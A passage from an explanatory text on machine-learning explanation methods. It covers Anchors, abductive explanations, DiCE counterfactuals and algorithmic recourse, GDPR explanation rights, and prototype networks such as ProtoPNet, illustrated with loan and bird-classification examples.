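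For the refused loan applicant, the first round has three candidates. "High income" has a precision of 0.25, because the model approves three quarters of the people with a high income. "No clean record" and "no collateral" tie at 0.75, so without the tolerance the bandit procedure could keep sampling them indefinitely to find out which is better. None of the three reaches 0.95. In the second round, "no clean record and no collateral" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, while the two pairs that include high income have a precision of 0.5. Adding high income to the first pair would halve its coverage, so the search returns the pair as it is. The anchor therefore leaves out her income, which had a positive SHAP score.

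### The same model with a different population

These figures assume that half of all applicants have a high income. The table shows what happens if fewer do and nothing else changes.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision if 50% have a high income | Precision if 8% do | Precision if 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1 | 0.625 | 0.94 | 0.9625 |
| No clean record | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.975 |
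| No collateral | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.975 |
| No clean record, no collateral | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 8%, "no clean record" passes by itself. At 5%, even the empty rule passes, and the best explanation for her refusal is that the model refuses nearly everyone. The model is identical in all three cases, so an anchor describes both the model and the population.

The 8% case could seriously mislead her. The 4% who are exceptions to "no clean record" all have a high income, as she does. The model approves half of the applicants with her income and no clean record, so the rule is reliable for the population but wrong half the time for people like her. The rule is also unstable, because "no collateral" is equally good and another run could return that instead.

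A classifier that rarely predicts one of its classes has the same problem as the 5% case, because the empty rule can explain every prediction of the common class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models for tabular data on balanced datasets, which makes this less likely.

The sampling method also affects which features can appear in a rule. Suppose again that the bank stores a postcode that matches the credit record exactly and that the model ignores. Under the literal definition of precision, samples include only people who fit the rule, so "bad postcode and no collateral" would have a precision of 1. If the program instead overwrites the postcode in randomly chosen rows, the rule's precision is 0.75 and it fails. Overwriting works like SHAP's marginal value function and has the same advantage and drawback when searching for shortcuts.

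### Rules that hold for every input

Unlike an anchor, an abductive explanation allows no exceptions, so it doesn't depend on a population. For the refused applicant, it happens to match the original anchor, and it doesn't change when only 5% of applicants have a high income.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives a simple way to compute one. The method translates the model into mathematical constraints and starts with all of the input's feature values. It then drops each value in turn and uses a solver to check whether any input with the remaining values would get a different prediction. If none would, the value is unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. In the loan example, the solver finds no approved applicant after income is dropped, so income stays out. Dropping either of the other two values would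 allow an approval, so the method keeps both.

The explanation can depend on the order in which features are tried. On pictures of handwritten digits, the researchers tried pixels from the top left to the bottom right, and the explanations kept the bottom of the image. They acknowledge that such explanations are logically correct but may give a user no reasonable hint about why the model chose that digit.

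### How often anchors fail the stricter test

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), the same three researchers tested anchors for boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each anchor, they used a solver to search for any input that fitted the rule but received a different prediction.

| Dataset | Anchors with at least one exception | Mean conditions in an anchor | Mean conditions after exact repair or trimming |
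|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These numbers look terrible because a single exception counts as a failure, even though anchors are allowed exceptions. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, anchors for boosted trees on the recidivism data held for 94.8% of the unseen cases they covered. Both results can be true because the solver searches every possible combination of features, including many that no real person has.

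Some exceptions are actual cases in the dataset, though. When a model labelled a pit viper as a reptile, Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset also fits this rule, but the model labels it an amphibian. The repaired rule has six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured this problem by estimating what share of all possible inputs fitting an anchor got the same prediction as the original input. Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99 for their small neural networks. The counted precision was lower by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for income. When they counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features, the gaps fell to 0.08, 0.21 and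 0.20. They conclude that Anchors' estimates are often unrealistically high. I think part of the gap comes from the choice of population, since counting every combination equally differs from sampling rows of real data. A gap of 0.34 still matters to a developer who wants to know how the model behaves on unusual applicants.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used background knowledge to exclude impossible inputs. With those inputs excluded, explanations from Anchors were usually correct more than 60% of the time, but most of the correct ones still contained unnecessary conditions.

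The problem also appears in newer tests on images. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked whether keeping an anchor's pixels fixed guaranteed the prediction when the other pixels changed within a set limit. The guarantee held for 25% of handwritten digits, 3% of small photographs of objects and 17% of traffic signs. This test is also harsh, because one carefully chosen change can defeat a rule that would pass random sampling.

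### Speed

Exact explanations are practical to compute for small models. In the first 2019 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues usually needed less than a second for networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons and up to 32 input features. For digits with 784 pixels, they needed about 53 seconds and could not find the smallest possible explanation within an hour. These limits change as solvers improve, and Vidal and Ferry note that the best solvers for one common type of optimisation problem have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

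Bassan and colleagues made the exact search faster by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network produces a range of outputs that is certain to contain the original's output, so any guarantee proved for it also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged neurons and retries. This cut computing time by 36% to 56%, but an explanation still took about two minutes for a digit and almost three hours for a traffic sign, compared with about a second or less for Anchors.

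Anchors is slow when the model itself is slow. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports average explanation times from 0.18 seconds for boosted trees to 513 seconds for Llama 3 8B, a language model used to classify film reviews. The paper's version of Anchors saves unfinished rules from earlier inputs, swaps in the most similar features of the new input and continues the search from there. This cut the time for Llama to 59 seconds and roughly halved it for the other models in the main comparison. The rules for Llama grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. With reuse, an explanation can also depend on which inputs the program has explained before, which seems undesirable for an audit that someone else has to reproduce.

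Létoffé and colleagues offer the sample-based check used in nuSHAP as an alternative to Anchors. The check is quick and requires a rule to hold for every member of a fixed sample, so it removes Anchors' 5% allowance for exceptions.

### The original user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors helped 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's behaviour. For the two tabular tasks, the students first saw ten predictions without explanations and guessed the model's output on ten new cases. They guessed again after seeing one explanation and again after two, using anchors for one task and LIME for the other. Two further tasks used a model that answers questions about an image. The students could always reply "I don't know". The table gives their accuracy when they did answer and, in brackets, the share of cases they answered.

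| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100.0% (43.1%) |
| Rearrest | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| Questions, first image | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Questions, second image | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

Anchors mainly helped students know when not to guess. On the income task, students with LIME were right on roughly 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while those with an anchor were right on 43% and wrong on none. Anchors were also quicker to use, and 21 of the 26 students preferred them. But after two explanations of the income model, accuracy was 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. The study didn't include SHAP or a task that involved finding a fault in a model.

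### Using a rule for diagnosis

An anchor's best feature for a developer is its checkable prediction about new cases. The developer can collect inputs that fit the rule, run the model and count the exceptions. For a photograph of a dog, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the image-question model's rule was the single word "What". The model answered "dog" to almost any question starting with that word, including a nonsensical one about a toenail in a flowchart. According to another rule, the recidivism model predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. The developer can then change only the race and see whether the prediction changes.

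A single anchor usually covers little of a model's behaviour. In tests on tabular data, average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also select a set of anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. Ten anchors covered about half of the recidivism data.

Rules become much less useful near a decision boundary, where almost any change alters the prediction. For one man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of his twelve features, so it covers almost nobody else. Anchors also has to divide numerical features into ranges first, as the Alan Turing Institute points out. The cutoff in a rule such as "credit score of 649 or less" may therefore come from that division and not from the model.

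Anchors is even harder to use on images, because a segment of one x-ray doesn't occur in another, so a rule based on it predicts little about new patients. The altered images are also very different from those in ordinary use. In the original paper, the network still recognised a beagle when parts of the dog appeared underwater or on a human body, which is informative about the network but not about the images it would normally classify. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital marker would do better to define "marker present" as a feature and test it directly.

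An anchor gives the refused applicant information that SHAP did not. When half of applicants have a high income, the first bank's anchor is "no clean record and no collateral". The second bank requires all three features, so its anchor would be either "no clean record" or "no collateral", since each guarantees a refusal there. But if she treats the rule as a list of things to fix, she will fix both at the first bank, where one would be enough, and only one at the second, where she needs both.

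## How DiCE finds changes that alter a prediction

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. In their example, someone who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and argued that counterfactuals can do this without explaining how the model works internally.

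Their ideal counterfactual alters the input as little as possible. As a search problem, this means finding the altered input c that minimises

yloss(f(c), y) + |x − c|

where x is the original input, f is the model and y is the desired output. The first term penalises c if the model's output for it is not the desired one, and the second penalises distance from the original.

Wachter and colleagues also noted that several different counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for a varied set. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced it in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* because a bank usually doesn't know which changes a particular applicant can make.

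### The objective

DiCE looks for k counterfactuals at once, c₁ to cₖ, by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The three terms stand for validity, proximity and diversity, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance them. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a range of values.

The validity term is a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z × logit(f(c))). The logit is the model's raw output before conversion to a probability, and z is 1 if the desired class is 1 and −1 if it is 0. When the desired class is 1, the loss is zero once the logit reaches 1, which normally corresponds to a probability of about 0.73. A loss that kept falling as the probability rose would tend to produce larger changes than the applicant needs.

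For numerical features, the distance is the average change, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature varies in the training data. For categorical features, it is the share that differ. A new university degree therefore counts the same as any other change of category, unless the user gives it more weight.

The diversity term is the determinant of K, a k × k matrix whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). Each entry is 1 if the two counterfactuals are identical and shrinks as they move apart. The determinant is 0 if any two counterfactuals are the same and approaches 1 when they are all far from one another.

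DiCE starts from random inputs and improves them by gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each feature would affect the objective and adjusts the features to lower it. During the search, it gives each category a number between 0 and 1, and at the end it picks the category with the highest number. An optional last step returns numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the prediction stays flipped. Users can also limit a feature to a range or forbid changes to it.

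This search needs the model's gradient, so the published version can't explain a decision tree directly. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) describes several alternatives. Some methods use a constraint solver, others try random inputs at increasing distances from the original input, and others move towards training examples that have the desired prediction.

### The refused applicant's options

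The loan model approves only three of the eight possible profiles, so we can list every counterfactual for the refused applicant without a search. She already has a high income and could add a clean record, collateral or both. Suppose we ask for two counterfactuals and measure distance by counting the features that differ. All three options are valid, so the first term of the objective is 0.

| Pair of counterfactuals | Mean distance from her profile | det(K) | Objective |
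|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record; collateral | 1 | 8/9 | −0.39 |
| Clean record; both | 1.5 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Clean record, twice | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both, twice | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first pair wins. Its two profiles differ in two features, the record and the collateral, so the off-diagonal entries of K are 1/3 and the determinant is 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9. DiCE's own distance for categories averages over the three features instead of counting them, which gives a determinant of 0.64 and the same winner. (Pairs with collateral in place of the clean record score the same as those in the table.)

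The variety matters to her because repairing a credit record can take years, while she may be able to offer collateral now. The two changes tie for nearest, so a method that returned only the nearest counterfactual might show her only the change to her record. If she says she can't change her record, DiCE can hold it fixed and return only the change in collateral.

The second bank requires all three features, so its only counterfactual for her is to have both a clean record and collateral. Counterfactuals show her how the banks differ in what she would need to change. The SHAP charts for both banks had the same shape, and the anchors would have misled her.

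### How well the search works

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about incomes, LendingClub loans, German credit risk and COMPAS rearrests, requesting up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 people. For small neural networks, nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and unique on all four datasets. Repeating a simpler search from random starting points worked about as well on LendingClub, but on COMPAS most of the ten counterfactuals it produced were duplicates or invalid.

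On the LendingClub dataset, DiCE's ten counterfactuals were up to eleven times as varied in their numerical features as those from the other methods. They were also farther from the original input, since more variety requires larger changes.

The researchers tested whether counterfactuals help someone predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs, using a simple program as a stand-in for a person. The program gave each new input the label of its nearest neighbour among the original input and the counterfactuals. With four counterfactuals for the income model, it scored an F1 of 0.44 on inputs close to the original, compared with 0.19 for LIME. (F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the program finds, and 1 is perfect.) But counterfactuals generated without the diversity term did about as well on most of the datasets, so the results are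 evidence for explaining with examples, not for diversity in particular.

In the more recent comparison by Ahmed and colleagues, which covers 27 methods, DiCE produced valid counterfactuals for everyone tested on COMPAS, German credit data and a consumer credit dataset. When the model was a neural network, Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded for only 74% of people on COMPAS and 70% on the consumer credit dataset.

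DiCE often suggested changing many inputs at once, though. For the neural network on consumer credit, it changed an average of 7.8 of the 20 inputs, while a method called CoGS changed 1.3 and was valid 98% of the time. Having five options may not help someone much if each requires about eight changes. DiCE was also slower, taking 349 seconds to explain at most 50 predictions, compared with 1.5 seconds for CoGS. On the German data, DiCE's sets of counterfactuals were about four times as varied as those from a rival method, but almost five times as far from the applicant's profile.

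### True of the model, but not always possible

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) call counterfactual tools inherently faithful because these tools run the model on each altered input, but acknowledge that the results may be less informative than other explanations. Running the model shows only what it outputs for that input. An applicant seeking recourse also needs to know whether she can make the change and whether it will still work when she reapplies.

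Many of DiCE's changes are impossible. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education in the income data, one counterfactual that would raise the predicted income above $50,000 was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals for this dataset changed the person's education, and more than a third of those changes were infeasible. Most of the infeasible changes added a degree without raising the person's age, and others removed a degree. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such cases afterwards with user-supplied rules, such as "more education requires a higher age", but these catch only the problems that someone has thought of.

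A counterfactual can also be unlike any real person without breaking an obvious rule. Ahmed and colleagues measured the average distance from each counterfactual to its five nearest training examples. For the neural network on consumer credit, the distance was 0.04 for CFVAE, 0.32 for DiCE, and 1.23 for a random search called Growing Spheres. CFVAE generates counterfactuals with a network that has learned what real profiles look like. Its counterfactuals were more realistic than DiCE's but required changes almost twice as large.

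The problem is worse for images, where the smallest change that flips a prediction may be too faint to see. Counterfactual methods for images therefore usually edit named concepts or replace parts of one picture with parts of another.

### Causes and consequences

DiCE changes each feature separately, but in real life one change often causes others. Suppose a bank approves people whose income and savings add up to at least £60,000. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £8,000 is £12,000 short, so a counterfactual might set her income at £52,000. If she would save a fifth of any pay rise, a rise of £10,000 is enough, and the counterfactual overstates the rise she needs by £2,000. The suggested change could also be too small. If the bank also gives credit for years in the same job, and she can only earn more by changing jobs, she may reach £52,000 and still be refused.

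In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed searching for interventions instead of altered profiles. An intervention sets one or more features, and a causal model then computes the effect on the rest before the classifier makes its prediction. In the savings example, this search would find the £10,000 rise. The method requires a known causal model, which a bank rarely has. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to this problem. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately avoided causal assumptions, which makes their counterfactuals easier to compute but less reliable as advice.

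A change can also flip the prediction without affecting the outcome the model predicts. Some of DiCE's counterfactuals for the income model include getting married. The model uses marital status because married people in the data have higher incomes, but getting married probably won't raise a person's pay. DiCE can't detect this because it uses only the trained model, as *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) emphasises. This may not matter to a loan applicant who wants approval, but it should matter to the bank, which could end up lending to people who have improved their profiles but not their ability to repay.

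Advice from DiCE can be unstable too. The search starts from random points and may not find the best answer, so a second run could give the same applicant a different list of changes. Two applicants with almost identical profiles could also receive different advice, which would be hard for a bank to justify.

### When the bank updates its model

An applicant may need months to follow a recommendation, and the bank may retrain its classifier in the meantime. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often counterfactuals still produce the desired prediction after the model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals, and tested the counterfactuals on 200 changed versions of each network. The changes included new training data, different random starting values and different network sizes.

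Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid 68% of the time on breast cancer data, 60% on wine quality, 59% on diabetes and 52% on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset. These rates are surprisingly low, given that even the most disruptive kind of update changed only about 5% of the networks' ordinary predictions. A search for the smallest change probably stops just across the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can reverse the new prediction.

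Some methods look for counterfactuals that will stay valid after the model is updated. RobX did best in this comparison, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals staying valid for every dataset and kind of model change. But on HELOC, even its milder setting required changing the input more than twice as much as Wachter and colleagues' method did. APΔS found closer counterfactuals than that method on all four datasets, and 95% of those for HELOC stayed valid. On the breast cancer data, though, only 11% stayed valid when the network was retrained from a different random start. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar spread when they moved from one German credit dataset to another. Validity on the new neural network ranged from 34% to 100% across seven methods that were designed to be robust or tested as robust methods.

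Neither comparison of updates included DiCE, so a bank that uses it would have to measure the survival rate itself. DiCE's hinge loss has a target probability of about 0.73 instead of just over 0.5, which should provide some margin, but the optional step that undoes small changes can use up that margin.

More robust advice may also be less fair. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, tested three robust methods on 39 datasets. More robust advice directed people more strongly towards profiles common among those with favourable outcomes, and these profiles tend to reflect the majority group. On most datasets, more robust advice also widened the gap between groups in social burden, which combines the effort recourse takes with how often the model rejects members of the group.

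Ganesh and colleagues argue that the bank should share the work of keeping its advice valid. Many equally accurate models usually exist, so the bank can train several and deploy one under which its earlier recommendations remain valid. If a recommendation has probability p of remaining valid under a randomly chosen model, the chance that it remains valid under at least one of k such models is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or about 94% when p = 0.6 and k = 3.

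This formula is too optimistic for a whole population, because the bank deploys one model for everyone and different applicants may need different models. In the experiments, the researchers chose the model under which the most recommendations worked. Choosing from 10 models raised validity, and choosing from 100 raised it further, but recommendations that almost always failed at first mostly kept failing. Still, the proposal seems fairer than asking every applicant to make a larger change in case the bank retrains its model.

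### What EU law asks for

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to one. The case concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

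Under the ruling, she can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If Dun & Bradstreet considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

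The judgment allows counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them, stating that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that sends only a counterfactual takes a risk, because the ruling also requires that people can understand which of their data the system used. The refused applicant's counterfactuals, for example, don't mention her income, although the bank used it.

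The ruling also does not create a right to recourse. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The ruling does not require a suggested change to be possible, or to work after an update.

The case shows that faithfulness also matters legally. According to the Austrian court, Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman information indicating very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A counterfactual computed on anything other than the model that made the decision could mislead her in the same way.

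### Finding faults with counterfactuals

A counterfactual can be very useful to a developer even when it is useless to an applicant. The COMPAS data include an African-American woman over 45 who was charged with a felony and had ten prior offences. The model predicted that she would be rearrested, and DiCE found that changing only her race, to Caucasian, reversed the prediction. This proves that the model's output depends on race for at least one person. Unlike a SHAP score, the proof does not depend on a choice of value function.

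A single counterfactual in which changing only a person's race reverses the prediction doesn't show how often this happens. The developer can find out without DiCE by switching the race of everyone in the test set, rerunning the model and counting how many predictions change. DiCE is more useful earlier, when the developer doesn't yet know which feature to suspect. For instance, if a bank's model used postcodes in place of credit records, DiCE could return a profile that differed from the applicant's only in its postcode.

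A model may still be biased even if DiCE finds no such case. The search may miss one, or race may matter only in combination with another change. The model may also rely on a feature closely related to race, so that changing race alone has no effect. For the same reason, deleting the race column may not remove the bias.

Settings chosen for recourse can hide evidence that a classifier relies on race or sex. A bank that uses DiCE to advise applicants will normally forbid changes to these features, because applicants can't act on them. DiCE then cannot return an example in which changing race alone reverses the decision. To check for such cases, the developer has to run the search again with those features free to change.

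Counterfactuals can also test claims from other explanation methods. Kim and colleagues had a language model write explanations of programs that play a survival game, using SHAP scores among other evidence. Their system then checked doubtful statements by running the program on an edited game situation or on a counterfactual found by search. With these checks, 46% of the predictions implied by the explanations came true, compared with 17% without them.

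## How prototype networks classify by resemblance

A prototype network, the first of the two built-in approaches, compares parts of a new image with stored examples, called prototypes, and adds up the resemblances to choose a class. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), in *This Looks Like That* and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. Rudin, whose case against post-hoc explanation appears in the first section, is a co-author.

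A prototype network's explanation is meant to resemble that of a birdwatcher, who might say that a bird is a red-bellied woodpecker because its head and wing look like a red-bellied woodpecker's head and wing.

### From image to class

ProtoPNet starts with a backbone, the part of an ordinary image network that turns pixels into features. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the backbone produces a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 positions holds a vector of 128 to 512 numbers that represents one patch of the image.

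A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, so the bird model has 2,000. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to all 49 patch vectors and converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

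| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

A near-perfect match counts for far more than a fairly good one. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one prototype with a similarity score of 6.5, and the wing matched another with a score of 4.4.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so a head counts equally wherever it appears in the picture. It then multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight for each class, adds up the results, and predicts the class with the highest total.

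Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give an invented example that is small enough to check by hand. A network with five prototypes distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins, and produces these similarities for one photograph:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
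| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The total for emperor is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47, and the total for royal is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. The names in the first column are only there to help the reader, since a real prototype network has no names for its vectors or the image patches they came from.

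### How training produces the prototypes

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages. The first trains the backbone and the prototypes together, keeping the final-layer weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The loss penalises wrong predictions, images with no patch close to a prototype of their own class, and images with any patch close to a prototype of another class. Training therefore pulls at least one patch of each woodpecker photograph towards a woodpecker prototype and pushes all its patches away from the sparrow prototypes.

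Training doesn't need labels for heads and wings, so a prototype doesn't have to represent either. It can represent any patch that distinguishes one species from the others. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes matched patches from several species, usually pieces of background, and they offer an automatic way to remove such prototypes. ProtoPDebug, a later tool, lets a person correct prototypes by hand.

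After the first stage, a prototype is a point in the space of vectors and may not correspond to any real image. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. The prototype is then exactly the vector of a known patch, which the network can show to the user.

Projection moves the prototypes, which could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly, relative to their distance from the image's patches, and the winning class's total is far enough above the others. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a large gap, about 14 between the top two totals, however little the prototypes move. A developer would learn more by measuring accuracy before and after projection.

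The third stage adjusts only the final weights. It penalises weights that connect a prototype to classes other than its own, so most of them shrink to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely on "this looks like a woodpecker" rather than "this doesn't look like a sparrow".

### What PIP-Net and ProtoViT changed

In PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, each number in a patch's vector stands for one prototype, so there are no stored vectors to compare with. A softmax function makes the numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1, which encourages the network to assign each patch to a single prototype. As in ProtoPNet, the network takes each prototype's highest value anywhere in the image and computes a weighted sum, but no weight can be negative (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*).

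PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered versions of the same image, and its loss rewards assigning a patch to the same prototype in both. This is meant to make the network treat patches as similar when people would. A second loss term makes sure that the network uses every prototype, and a third favours few non-zero weights. To show users a prototype, PIP-Net displays the training patches that score highest on it. Unlike ProtoPNet's projected patches, these take no part in the calculation.

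ProtoViT replaces ProtoPNet's convolutional backbone with a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into small squares and exchanges information among all of them. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, wanted prototypes that could change shape, because a rectangle around a bird's head may contain several features at once. They therefore gave each prototype several parts, which match separate squares of the image.

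The network matches prototype parts to image squares greedily. It finds the closest pair, sets both aside, and looks for the next pair among the squares near the square just matched. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1, so a prototype with four parts can score at most 4. The network can also learn to drop unnecessary parts from a prototype.

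ProtoViT keeps the projection step, which an earlier transformer model, ProtoPFormer, skipped because projection lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues object that an unprojected prototype may be arbitrarily far from its nearest training patch, in which case showing that patch to a user does not explain anything.

### The arithmetic is faithful

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, reports that researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its final layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two properties, but the third has to be tested.

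The weighted sum shows exactly how a change in one similarity score would change a class's total. If the similarity to the royal penguin's crests fell from 2 to 0, the royal total would fall by exactly 30. SHAP offers no comparable guarantee about what happens when one feature changes. In the terms that Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs use, the weighted sum is causally faithful. The doubts about prototype networks concern what they call semantic faithfulness, which is whether a similarity score represents what a person takes it to represent.

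Even the causal part can mislead readers when developers display it carelessly. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, found two such mistakes in networks that classify text. The first was to rank prototypes by similarity alone, ignoring the weights. For the penguin, this would put the emperor's neck patch second, above the crests, although the patch adds nothing to the royal total and the crests add 30. The second mistake was to skip projection and show the nearest training text as if it were the prototype.

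Both mistakes are easy to fix. Koulogeorge and colleagues rank prototypes by similarity multiplied by weight, allow only positive weights, and project each prototype onto a training example. Across several language tasks, these changes lowered one kind of network's average score by 2.9 points and raised the averages of two others by about 0.7 and 0.6 points.

### What the similarity responds to

A user who sees two patches side by side has to guess whether the network matched them on the shape of the beak, the colour of the feathers or something that people can't see. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) was an early attempt to explain such matches by measuring how much a prototype's similarity depends on properties such as colour and contrast.

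In the best-known early criticism, *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They challenged each direction with an experiment, using ProtoPNets with three different backbones.

In the first, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then changed the pixel values by at most 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, to move the match elsewhere. The altered photograph looked the same to people, and the network still named the right species. But in one example the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before.

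The first experiment required deliberately designed noise, which a developer may never encounter. The second is more worrying because the problem it exposed could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the images of 100 of the 200 species as JPEGs and trained networks on the mixture. They then tested the networks on images of those 100 species, with and without compression. The two versions look almost identical to people, but similarity scores fell sharply on the uncompressed images, and accuracy fell too. The networks had learned to rely on traces of compression, while their explanations still showed parts of birds.

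Medical images from different hospitals can differ in equally subtle ways. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an NIH x-ray were each enough to identify its source. A prototype network trained on those images could show a patch of lung whose similarity score came partly from the hospital's equipment, and a radiologist would have no way to tell. Looking through all of a network's prototypes works well for finding visible, localised shortcuts, such as a metal token in the corner, but poorly for finding those spread across the whole image.

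Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful. They found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. PIP-Net is trained on pairs of altered images, which addresses the same lack of robustness. Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, colour, sharpness and compression of images and found that PIP-Net's prototypes were more stable than those of ProtoPNet and of ProtoPool, a version of ProtoPNet in which classes share prototypes.

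### Which pixels caused a match

To choose which part of an image ProtoPNet shows, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of values. A patch vector can depend on pixels well outside this rectangle, because every layer of the backbone mixes in information from neighbouring positions. The method assumes instead that each position in the grid depends on the pixels directly beneath it.

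ProtoViT makes the problem worse in one respect. Before comparing an image square with a prototype, it subtracts a vector that summarises the whole image. Every similarity therefore depends on the entire photograph, not just on the squares the network highlights.

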